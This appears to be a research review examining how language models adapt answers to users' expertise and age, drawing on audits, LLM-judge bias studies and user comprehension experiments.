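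Users with less expertise may leave more of the important details out of their questions. In a small experiment for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. Their messages were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%. A model therefore has less information when it answers the second group, even if it treats everyone alike. To isolate the effect of expertise, a legal audit would have to give every user the same facts of the case. No such audit seems to exist yet for law or programming.

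### What the factual floor changed

In the second half of the smoking audit, the models received a system prompt listing the core facts that answers had to include: the approved forms of nicotine replacement, the two prescription drugs by generic and brand name, common withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and the health risks of smoking. The prompt also forbade models to leave out drug names because of a user's apparent age, to refer users elsewhere instead of answering, or to shorten an answer because the user seemed young or inexpert. It included the pregnancy exception mentioned earlier.

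The table compares answers with and without the floor. The fact counts exclude the pregnancy question, while the other columns cover all four.

| Model | Facts, without | Facts, with | Words, without | Words, with | Referrals, without | Referrals, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10 | 4.66 | 194 | 248 | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71 | 5.08 | 199 | 350 | 19% | 7% |
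| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 | 5.14 | 1,117 | 456 | 50% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 | 5.77 | 1,123 | 597 | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 | 6.05 | 453 | 347 | 7% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 | 5.53 | 622 | 296 | 26% | 5% |

Five models mentioned more facts, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was too small to be significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 did so even though their answers were shorter. These gains are partly due to the design, because the prompt asks for five of the seven things that the search counts. They show that a short instruction can make models include particular facts, but they do not show that the advice became more helpful.

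Grok 4.3 lost 0.61 facts per answer, and Yousefi and colleagues suggest that it compressed its answers too much. The share of its answers that mentioned health risks did fall from 83% to 63%, against the instruction. The share that mentioned stopping "cold turkey" fell from 56% to 4%, but the researchers consider that drop correct because the prompt told models not to promote methods without good evidence. Without the cold-turkey item, Grok's average falls only from about 5.58 to 5.49 facts, so most of the apparent loss comes from counting a discouraged method as a useful fact.

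The floor narrowed the gap between novices and experts in three of the five models that had shown one. In the printed examples, Claude Sonnet's answer to the pulmonologist included two of the seven facts without the floor and five with it. The floor closed the expertise gap less completely than the age gap, perhaps partly because the prompt's ban on shortened answers protects users who seem young or inexpert but doesn't mention experts.

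Giving everyone the same facts is not always right, as the results for age show. Without the floor, GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. With the floor, it named them in 83% of its answers to 16-year-olds. But US regulators have not approved these drugs to help adolescents quit smoking, and according to official guidance there is too little evidence to recommend for or against treatment at that age. An answer to a 16-year-old might reasonably name the drugs and explain why they are not a first choice, but giving a teenager the same advice as an adult would be a mistake. Yousefi and colleagues therefore want a floor that takes age into account. Expertise is not a comparable reason to change the advice, because the recommended treatments are the same for a pulmonologist and an office manager.

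### Should experts get the basics?

Yousefi and colleagues write "Vary the wrapping, not the contents", and Akpinar and colleagues also want factual content to stay the same whoever asks. Cao and Huang instead argue that a good answer for an expert leaves out the foundations. Which approach is better depends on how well a model can infer what an expert already knows, and on how much experts mind being told it again.

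Doctors face the same problem when they treat other doctors. In *Evaluation of Standard-of-Care Practices Among Physicians Who Treat Other Physicians* (2022), Avinger, McClary and colleagues interviewed 21 physicians at a cancer centre. Fourteen said they used more advanced medical language with these patients, and nine said they discussed research and data in more depth. None reported offering different treatments or tests. The researchers point out that the physicians may not have noticed when they departed from usual practice. Offering the same treatment also doesn't guarantee the same explanation. Still, the practice they described is close to a factual floor, because they adapted their wording but offered the same options.

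For *When doctor becomes patient*, Domeyer-Klenske and Rosenbaum (2012) interviewed 29 primary care physicians, who often said it was a challenge to avoid assumptions about what a physician-patient knows. In *Advice from a Clinician Patient*, Danielsen (2013), a clinician who had spent a lot of time as a patient, asks doctors to use more advanced language with such patients but to give them "as much information as you would any other patient". Danielsen also admits to mentioning their profession to avoid being spoken to like a child.

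That admission complicates Yousefi and colleagues' worry that if experts who describe their background get fewer facts, people will have a reason to withhold context that could improve their answers. Some people mention their expertise because they want to skip the basics, and a model that explains the basics anyway also discourages them from mentioning it. Danielsen asked for a different register rather than less information, which suggests a way to address both concerns.

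Experts may not mind a little extra explanation. In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026), 251 people used a scripted shopping assistant. Some saw only technical recommendations, such as 8 to 16 GB of RAM, while others also saw a sentence about what RAM does, a label such as "mid-range", or both. Novices found the versions with explanations more helpful and felt that they learned more. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions. That doesn't prove the experts didn't mind the explanations, and they had rated their own knowledge. One added sentence per component is also far less than a page of basics. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that experts need every explanation removed.

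An expert may also want an answer to include a fact they already know, so that they can confirm it. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, experts mainly used the assistant as a sanity check. According to the study, a system that judged expertise by wording could also mistake novices for experts and give them terse, technical answers, because novices often typed questions that closely matched the wording of the test.

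### The pulmonologist's case

The pulmonologist persona is a good test for both positions because it claims to know the research on quitting smoking. It is also realistic. According to *Smoking among healthcare professionals is a contradictory behavior with public health implications*, a review by Mălăescu and Mihălțan (2026), 6.6% of 802 respondents from Spain's society of lung specialists and thoracic surgeons smoked.

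Medical training doesn't guarantee that a doctor knows how to quit smoking. Mălăescu and Mihălțan report that only about a third of UK medical schools give students practical training in helping people stop. In *Persistent Misperceptions about Nicotine among US Physicians*, Bover Manderski, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) surveyed family doctors, internists and obstetricians. Of those asked about nicotine "on its own", 82.3% agreed that it directly contributes to cancer, which the researchers class as a misperception. A doctor who believes this might well avoid nicotine patches. More recently, *Healthcare providers' beliefs about the health effects of nicotine and electronic cigarettes* used a differently worded question at one medical centre and found far fewer such errors, though many staff still made them. These surveys support giving a minimum set of facts to doctors in general more than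 to this pulmonologist, because an earlier survey by Bover Manderski's group found that pulmonologists were generally the least likely to hold such beliefs.

Some facts on the list are worth repeating even if the pulmonologist knows all of them. Yousefi and colleagues point out that someone can know that varenicline exists without ever having looked into taking it. Naming the treatments presents them as options for this particular smoker, and Claude Sonnet's terse answer did so in about a dozen words. This reader probably loses nothing if the answer omits the health risks of smoking, because a lung specialist sees them at work and still smokes after years of knowing about them. But omitting the risks lowers the fact count as much as omitting the medication would.

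Referral to a doctor may matter more for the pulmonologist than for the office manager. The recommendations that Avinger and colleagues collected include a warning that physician-patients may be tempted to treat themselves or skip follow-up appointments. People who can write prescriptions and want to keep a habit secret have the means and a motive to treat themselves. Yet all six models referred experts less often than novices. The factual floor narrowed this difference in every model but also made referrals rarer overall.

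A floor also wouldn't produce the advice about shame, which responds to what the pulmonologist revealed. Cao and Huang's rule would leave space for that advice by dropping the basics, but it would also drop the treatments if a model counted them as basics. A good answer for this reader would name the treatments in a sentence of technical language, suggest seeing a colleague about them, and use the rest to discuss the secrecy and any shame behind it. It could skip the health risks. It would still score lower on the seven-item list than a good answer for the office manager.

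## Do model evaluators reward the appearance of tailoring?

An answer can contain phrases that suggest it is tailored to its reader, such as "since you're new to this", without suiting that reader. A judge that scores personalisation should be able to distinguish such phrases from real tailoring. *APM* reports an experiment in which real tailoring was impossible because the models that wrote the answers had no information about the user.

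### The fake-personalisation experiment

The researchers took 100 prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chats, and had the open model Qwen3.5-27B answer each one three times: once with no system prompt, once with a fake-personalisation prompt to write as if it knew the user well, and once with a prompt that asked only for a warm style. A far smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also answered all 100 prompts without a system prompt.

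One judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated all the answers for quality and for personalisation. It rated personalisation in three ways: without any description of a user, with a random profile of style traits (such as "anxious" or "tech-savvy"), and with a random persona of an invented American.

| Answers from | Quality | Personalisation, no user described | Personalisation, trait profile | Personalisation, persona |
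|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, no system prompt | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Larger model, fake-personalisation prompt | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Larger model, warmth prompt | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Smaller model, no system prompt | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The fake-personalisation prompt raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no description of the user. Quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46, so an evaluation that reported only personalisation would have presented worse answers as a large improvement. The judge couldn't check whether an answer fitted the user without that description. Its score of 8.89 may accurately rate how personal the text sounds, but it doesn't measure tailoring.

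With a persona, the judge could compare the answer with a particular person. The writer had never seen that persona, so any match was by chance, but the score still rose from 0.81 to 1.78. With the trait profile, the score rose from 4.87 to 5.48. The warmth prompt raised the trait-profile score slightly more, so a friendlier tone could account for that whole rise.

The average persona score rose from 0.81 to 1.78. It is safer to describe this as a rise of about one point than as the 120% the researchers report, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. The stated scale runs from 1 to 10, so an average of 0.81 means that some scores fell outside it.

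A second problem is that the judge's personalisation scores partly reflected better writing. The smaller model's answers scored 16% to 30% lower for personalisation than the larger model's, although neither model had any information about the user. *APM* avoids both problems with a benchmark that assigns users' preferences at random.

The experiment used one judge and one family of writers. It included no answers written with real information about the user, so it can't show whether the judge would prefer fake tailoring to real tailoring. It also didn't test fake tailoring to expertise, such as an answer that opens with "As a chemist, you'll know this already" and continues with the text that anyone would get.

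### How people rated personalised answers

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had models write answers using real information about users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People then rated the answers. The researchers split personalisation into three steps: extracting traits from a user's old chats, choosing the traits that matter for a new question, and writing the answer.

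Models made mistakes at the first two steps. People found problems with an additional 22% of the extracted traits when the chats were real rather than invented. More than half of the doubtful traits were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. At the second step, human raters marked about 20% of traits as relevant to a question, while five models marked 40% to 60%.

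The models agreed with one another about relevance (average kappa 0.60) more than they agreed with people (0.30), so agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either is right. The instructions may have caused some of the gap, though. Raters had to answer yes if a trait would change the reply in any way, including its tone, and a literal reader would often say yes.

For the third step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the traits that most of the human raters had judged relevant. Three people then compared a personalised answer with a generic one, in random order, for 80 items. They rated each trait from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), for a total of 1,101 ratings. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as worse than or tied with the generic ones, though the average rating of 3.18 slightly favoured personalisation.

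The five models that had written the answers also judged them.

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every model rated the personalised answers higher than people did. Llama's ratings were by far the highest, but they also had the highest correlation with people's. A model that overrates personalised answers can still be useful for ranking two personalised systems, since it may inflate both ratings by the same amount. It is much less useful for deciding whether personalised answers are better than generic ones, because then it inflates only the personalised answers' ratings.

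The correlations look poor partly because the raters disagreed among themselves. The average correlation between two raters was only 0.325. By a standard formula, a fourth rater who agreed with the others to the same extent would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the three. Llama and Claude come fairly close to that, but Qwen and Gemma don't. Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to predict the human ratings, whose predictions reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

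The study's results are not specific to expertise, because the traits include interests, occupations and formatting preferences as well as knowledge. The three raters also had to guess what a stranger would prefer, because the traits came from other people's chats.

### Naming the user's traits

Zhang and colleagues think the judges' generous scores come partly from "mechanical attribute invocation", in which an answer mentions something about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but otherwise hardly changes. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, the Language Interaction Lab's summary of the study, gives a related example in which a chatbot suggests a computer-themed holiday because the user once mentioned being a software developer.

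To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-5.4 identify the answers that explicitly mentioned a trait, then compared each judge's average ratings of answers with and without a mention. Several of the open models rated the answers with a mention higher. People rated the two groups almost the same (a difference of 0.03 on the five-point scale), as did GPT-5.4 (−0.07). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated answers with a mention 0.39 points lower.

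Models that named traits more often in their own answers also tended to reward other answers more for doing so, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude named a trait in only 5% of its answers, the lowest rate of the five models. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Of the 120 ways to order five models, five match a given ranking at least that closely, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time. The pattern is plausible but needs testing on more models.

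Another weakness of the comparison is that the answers that mentioned a trait may also have differed from the others in length or quality. Comparing otherwise identical answers with and without the mention would better isolate its effect.

Zhang and colleagues write that such phrases can strike users as robotic or intrusive, but their ratings show only that people didn't reward the phrases. A bereaved user might mind reading "as someone who recently lost a grandparent" much more than a stranger would.

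Naming a trait can also be useful. If a model writes "I'm assuming you've done a titration before", readers can object if the assumption is wrong. A judge with Claude's bias might mark this sentence down, while one of the open models might reward it even if the assumption had no effect on the rest of the answer. Neither score would show whether the model had set the right level.

### Rubrics that leave out substance

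Some model judges ignore substance because researchers instruct them to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) introduces a way to train a model on the messages users send after an answer. If a user replies "too technical", for example, the method compares the original answer with what the model would have written had it seen that message, and adjusts the model accordingly.

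In one experiment, a model wrote summaries for simulated users. One user preferred concise, casual, beginner-friendly text, and another detailed, professional, expert-level text. After each round of training, a judge compared the new model's summaries with the original model's. The judge was instructed to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and was told "Do NOT judge factual correctness". For the beginner-friendly profile, the trained model won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200.

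This rubric suits the experiment, which was meant to see how quickly a model picks up a preference for a style. Also rewarding accuracy would have made the result harder to interpret. But the win rate doesn't measure whether the summaries stayed correct. The researchers tested the general knowledge of models they trained on real conversations, but not of the models that learned these styles.

Treating such a win rate as evidence of better answers for beginners or experts is dangerous. Suppose a judge compares two answers to the bleach question, both meant for an expert. One says plainly that the mixture gives off chlorine and that nobody should make it. The other discusses "the acidification of hypochlorite solutions" at length and concludes that good ventilation makes the practice acceptable. A judge that follows the style-only rubric would probably choose the second answer, despite its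 dangerous advice, because its language is more technical.

Kleine Buening and colleagues at least state the exclusion openly. A broad request to pick the answer that "better suits an expert" doesn't specify how much correctness counts, so judges may weigh it differently. A judge given a broad rubric might also credit a model with tailoring when it has only followed a request. For example, if a user described as a novice asks for the reaction equation, the model can provide it without assessing the user's level.

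### One description for the writer and the judge

The same experiment is circular in a way that is common in this research. The researchers gave the same user profile to the judge and to the simulated user whose replies trained the model. The trained model's main rival, a model with the preferences in its prompt, also relied on the profile. A high win rate therefore shows that the trained model's summaries match the profile, but not that the profile describes real beginners or experts.

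According to this profile, an expert wants detail, "complex sentence structures and sophisticated wording", whereas Cao and Huang's experts want terse prose. The chemist's short reply about bleach would suit Cao and Huang's experts but would probably lose under this profile. A writer and a judge that shared either description could produce a high score, but high scores under the two descriptions would support opposite advice about how to write for experts.

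The shared assumption can be unstated. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes pairs of answers, one of which is preferred for a given persona. Preferred and rejected answers were about equally long overall, but for the persona of an AI professor the preferred ones were clearly longer. The researchers suspect this reflects an assumption that professors want as much detail as possible. The word "expert" also appeared unusually often in GPT-4's reasoning about that persona.

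A shared description can also be wrong about the individual. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a user has selected and then tailors reports to that profile. One problem they found in interviews with 21 users was that profiles overstated the user's expertise. An assistant with such a profile may leave terms undefined that the reader doesn't know. A judge working from the same profile will count the omission as good tailoring.

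### Guessing what another person prefers

A judge could predict what a particular person would like instead of relying on a fixed description of experts. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was an early test of this idea. Models were given a persona based on a real person, along with two responses, and asked which one the person had preferred or given. Random guessing would be right half the time.

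GPT-4, the best of the four models, was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets. One dataset was easy because the correct response revealed a trait from the persona, as "I love hiking" would for someone who enjoys the outdoors. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on that dataset but averaged 65% on the other three.

Dong and colleagues blame "persona sparsity," meaning that a description often lacks the information needed to predict a preference. Knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like. Descriptions of expertise have the same problem. "Pulmonologist" suggests which words a reader knows, but not whether they want a quick check of one fact or a long discussion.

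The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence. On survey questions about political and social opinions, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, but it was that confident in only 16% of cases. Discarding the other 84% may be acceptable when ranking two systems, though the cases that are kept could be unusually stereotypical.

People guessed other people's answers about as well as GPT-4 did. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority of three human annotators was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, a difference of three questions. In any study that validates a judge against outside raters, the raters may therefore be wrong about the user as often as the judge is.

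Those models are now old, but later work found a similar weakness. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four chat systems, some personalised, and had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four systems in roughly the same order as the real people did. But their individual judgements agreed with the real person's far less than people agreed with themselves, and they showed a stronger bias towards answers in certain positions on the screen. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by then, so a newer simulator might do better.

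Balepur and colleagues compared judges with real users more directly. Their assistant proposes actions before it writes a report, such as adding a section on a certain method. A judge that saw the user's papers preferred personalised actions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the actions. This is unsurprising, because the judge could see which actions matched the papers. But the personalised actions contradicted the user's question more often, in 16% to 28% of cases compared with 7% to 11% for generic ones. In an early study, five participants liked the two kinds about equally.

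Later, the researchers asked model judges to predict whether the 21 interviewed users had been satisfied with particular profiles, actions and reports. Users were satisfied with 73% of them. No judge did better than a rule that always predicts the most common rating.

Few studies would detect this failure. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a major language-technology conference in 2025 and found that 17 used model judges and only two ran studies with real end users.

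### Length, layout and technical vocabulary

Judges also prefer certain stylistic features regardless of who the user is. This matters for tailoring because answers for beginners and experts differ in these same features. For instance, a judge that favours long answers might rate GPT-5.5's long answers to experts in the smoking audit above its shorter ones to novices, whether or not either suited its readers.

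*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested several of these preferences by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. It covered ordinary model judges and reward models, whose scores developers use to train chatbots. Reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, where the mismatch was over 50%. They also overvalued long and flattering answers. The mismatch was smallest for structured layout, at about 15%. Ordinary judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

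The preference for jargon is the most worrying of these for tailoring. If a reward model scores answers higher for using technical terms, a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to sound as if it were addressing an expert, whoever the user is. The preference for vagueness could lead a reward model to favor answers that leave out specific facts. That would hurt a beginner who needs the name of a drug at least as much as it would hurt a pharmacist.

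More recent tests suggest the preference for longer answers has weakened. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges using MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions. The bias was below 0.011 for every judge, about a tenth of the effects reported in studies of 2023 models.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that models differ in whether they favour padded answers. When one answer was a padded version of the other, three judges, including a Llama model, preferred the padded one, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges usually and correctly chose the longer one.

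The bias figures in these two studies come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Padding an answer on purpose is a harsher test than comparing answers that happen to differ in length. A researcher who knows only that "judges like long answers" might correct for a bias that the chosen judge doesn't have.

A preference for generally good writing can also look like knowledge of the user, as it did with the two Qwen models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) asks reward models to choose the answer that better meets a particular user's criteria. The models chose correctly 70% to 75% of the time without any information about the user. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between personal criteria and general ones, such as a clear structure and practical advice, and consider the overlap a realistic feature of preferences rather than a flaw in the test. Even so, a score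 of 75% does not show that a judge used information about the user.

### Do narrow rubrics and stronger judges solve the problem?

One defence of model judges is that many of these failures come from vague questions. Judges agree with people much better when a rubric asks for something specific. *APM* supports this. It chose gpt-oss-120b after checking how consistently several models rated narrow traits. Each model scored how far an answer followed a principle, such as being persuasive, and separately how far the answer avoided it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two scores should add up to about 11, and gpt-oss-120b came close. The model that gave fake personalisation 8.89 was therefore reliable on narrower questions.

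Other studies report high agreement with narrow criteria:

- In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria.
- In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored the severity of specific errors in the use of stored preferences. Its agreement with two human annotators, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.87.

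A precise rubric can lead a judge to penalize answers for naming the user's traits rather than reward them. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge looking for irrelevant personal details flagged an answer to a basic economics question that included the phrase "Given your background as a retired police officer".

So the reply is right about features that a reader can point to in the text, but it is less convincing about whether an answer suits someone. In *iPrefBench* and the study of stored preferences, the human annotators and the judge used the same kind of criteria, so their agreement shows that they applied the criteria in the same way.

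*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) asked the broader question of which of two answers was more personalised and useful. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 90% of cases. But the raters were nine computer science graduate students who read the same profiles as the judge, not the users themselves. Given Dong and colleagues' results, their agreement with the judge is a poor guide to what the users would have said.

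*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that model evaluators may have particular trouble judging whether an answer suits a user's expertise. Judges came closest to human raters when the rubric described something visible in the text, such as wordiness. When the meaning of a rubric level depended on knowing the range of work a population produces, such as essays by language learners, every language model, including the best, erred in the same direction. The researchers can't say whether the cause was an overly literal reading of the rubric, shared assumptions from training or a tendency to avoid top marks.

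"Defines its technical terms" is a criterion of the first kind, while "suitable for a novice" is one of the second, because suitability depends on what novices know and where they get stuck.

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people and model judges agreed on 89.5% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 50% for personalised ones, where the model judges always agreed with one another. This is weak evidence against the model judges because the personalised sample was very small, the researchers had picked cases on which the models agreed, and the human raters agreed with one another only 40% of the time. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

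The evidence that stronger judges do better is mixed. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, *Reliability without Validity* found that agreement rose from a kappa of 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.88 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, but three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, averaged only 0.47. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 came closest to people in ignoring mentions of a trait, but Llama 3.3, a much older model, tracked people's overall ratings slightly better. Newer models may well improve, but they would still have to rely on the description they receive, and a label such as "novice" leaves out most of what a particular reader knows.

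## Do readers gain from answers tailored to their level?

Researchers can measure a reader's gain in three ways: satisfaction, comprehension and performance. A rating is enough to measure satisfaction with the answer, but measuring comprehension takes a test with right and wrong responses. Performance is how well the reader then does a task, such as passing an exam or choosing a treatment.

A tailored answer can improve a reader's satisfaction, understanding or decisions without improving the other two. A patient may be pleased with a simple explanation but still take the wrong dose, and another may understand every word but put off seeing a doctor. Most of the evidence concerns satisfaction because it is the easiest to measure. This evidence includes Zhang and colleagues' human ratings and the satisfaction scores for the Copilot conversations.

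### Ratings of tailored and ordinary answers

The best evidence that users like tailored answers comes from Park and colleagues' study of 40 students. Each student spent 25 minutes on each of three tasks, which covered molecular symmetry, process scheduling in an operating system, and the accounts of companies that own other companies. For each question, the chatbot showed an ordinary answer and one tailored to the level the student had picked, and the student rated each from 1 to 5. The ordinary answers averaged 3.71 and the tailored ones 4.36.

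The researchers didn't tell the students which answer was tailored, and they showed the two side by side in random order. A student who had just picked "novice" might still have guessed that the tailored answer was the one with more basic explanations.

The result provides little evidence about experts. Only 45 of the 1,270 questions came from students who called themselves experts on the topic, and 31 of those were about computer science. Novices asked 651. Students had to ask at least ten questions per task and averaged fewer than eleven, so they may have asked some only to meet the quota.

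Style alone could account for the higher ratings, because nobody counted the facts in the two answers. Content did change in at least one printed example, where the novice's version starts with the molecule and builds up to a concept through simpler ones. Length could also explain the ratings. Park and colleagues write that they controlled for verbosity by generating both answers with the same settings, but those settings fix only the randomness and the maximum length, so one answer could still be longer than the other. The tailored answers also came from a prompt full of advice on clear explanation, which might improve an answer for anyone. Showing novices some of the answers meant for experts would have helped to rule this out.

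In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to their old questions, this time from a newer model, GPT-5.3. Each question now had three answers, again unlabeled and in random order: an ordinary one, one tailored to the level the student had reported, and one tailored to the level that Park and colleagues' system had inferred.

| Student's level | Questions | Ordinary | Reported level | Inferred level |
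|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, satisfaction ratings rose from 3.59 to 4.01 when answers were tailored to the level students reported, and to 3.98 when they were tailored to the level the system inferred. The difference between the two tailored conditions was not significant, so the system's occasional mistakes about a student's level did little to lower satisfaction. Intermediate students gained almost nothing from answers written for their reported level. Experts gained the most, but that result is based on only 25 questions.

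The original study also included a nine-question quiz on the three topics. Students who called themselves novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 correct answers, depending on the topic, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7, so the students' descriptions of themselves had some basis. The quiz can't show whether tailoring helped them learn, because every student saw both answers to every question and could have learned from either. Testing that would have required giving some students only tailored answers and others only ordinary ones.

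### Plain summaries of research papers

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) more directly compared readers with different knowledge of a topic. Its three experiments had 199, 191 and 203 participants from Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Each participant read summaries of three research papers, each at a different level of complexity, then rated the summaries and said how familiar they were with each topic. The most complex summary consisted of sentences from the paper itself. The plainest was for a high school student in the first experiment and for someone with a fifth-grade reading level in the third. In the second, GPT-3 wrote versions for audiences from first graders to college-educated adults, and the researchers used the one that an automatic measure ranked least complex.

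The researchers distinguish "plainness" from "information content", which is close to the distinction between style and substance. In the first two experiments, the plain versions could leave things out. In the third, GPT-3.5 rewrote the original text sentence by sentence, with instructions to explain details instead of removing them. The table shows how much higher the plainest version scored than the original on five-point scales, among readers who had never heard of the topic.

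| Writer of the plain version | Average length | Information kept | Easier to read by | More confident of understanding by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science writer | 359 words | 48% | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| GPT-3 | 259 words | 42% | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| GPT-3.5, told to keep details | 1,005 words | 98% | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Most of the plain version's advantage disappeared when it kept nearly all the information. Readers may therefore have liked the first two plain versions largely because they were short and left out the difficult parts. But the third was also about twice as long as the original texts, which averaged 483 words, and a long text can be tiring even if each sentence is easy. The experiments also used different writers and readers, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

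None of the three experiments tested comprehension. Readers rated how confident they felt in their understanding, and someone who has read only half of the information may feel confident because they don't know about the rest. August and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simplified summaries can make people overconfident. Also, 14 of the 120 passages that GPT-3 wrote for the second experiment contained incorrect information, and one of the researchers replaced them before readers saw them.

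Readers who knew more about a topic rated all the versions about equally, but they read less of the plain ones. Each summary had five sections that readers could open or ignore. In the first experiment, the most knowledgeable readers skipped an average of 0.68 more sections in the plainest version than in the original, and in the second they skipped 0.90 more. Readers skipped the section on the study's limitations most often. If knowledgeable readers do skip the limitations in plain text, a plain answer could leave them knowing less than a technical one containing the same facts.

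The evidence for this is thin, though. In the first experiment, only 26 of the 597 ratings came from readers at the highest level of familiarity that anyone chose. In the second, 54 of 573 ratings came from readers who said they had written research papers on the topic, compared with none in the first. That is hard to believe of crowdworkers, and the second experiment had looser entry requirements, so some of these readers were probably clicking carelessly. In the third, the readers who skipped more were moderately familiar with the topic, and they did so in the middle version.

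### A comprehension test with 4,563 readers

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, tested what readers understood. The researchers, who work at Google, had Gemini simplify 31 excerpts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance while losing as little information as possible. They refined the prompt with other Gemini models, which split each text into single claims and penalised the simplified version for losing or distorting any of them. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original, the simplified text or both. Participants answered two multiple-choice questions about each excerpt.

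With the text still in view, readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was much larger for excerpts from biomedical papers, at 14.6 points. When readers could not look back at the text, scores were lower but the average gain was about the same.

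This is good evidence that a change of wording alone can improve comprehension. The researchers wrote the questions before seeing the simplified texts, so they couldn't have written them to favour those texts. Some content may still have changed, because a model checked the texts and its rules penalised additions only if they were false or off topic. Gemini could have added a helpful explanation without losing points.

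The experiment doesn't show that different readers need different texts. Guidroz and colleagues excluded anyone who had studied the subject of the excerpts, since they might answer from memory. If experts would have understood the simplified versions equally well, they wouldn't need a separate version for comprehension.

Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers and found the questions easier. Their confidence rose significantly even in biology and in literature and philosophy, where the paper does not highlight a gain in accuracy. Readers' confidence may therefore not reliably show how much they understood.

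### Exam scores with a personalised assistant

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* is one of the few studies to measure performance. Users of a business software platform answered two sets of eight questions from its certification exams, with ten minutes for each set. They used an ordinary AI assistant for one set and a personalised one for the other, in random order. "Passive" means that the system set each user's level, in this case from their job role and experience, and they could not adjust it.

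The personalised assistant changed both style and substance. Its instructions were to give novices plain language, more detail and step-by-step directions, and to give experts deeper knowledge in fewer words with more jargon. Sixteen people took part, but three experts never used the assistant, which left 13 for the analysis. These are the percentages of correct answers, counting only questions on which the participant consulted the assistant:

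| Assistant | Novices (5 people) | Intermediates (4) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.2 | 56.3 | 68.3 |
| Personalised | 56.0 | 51.3 | 74.2 |

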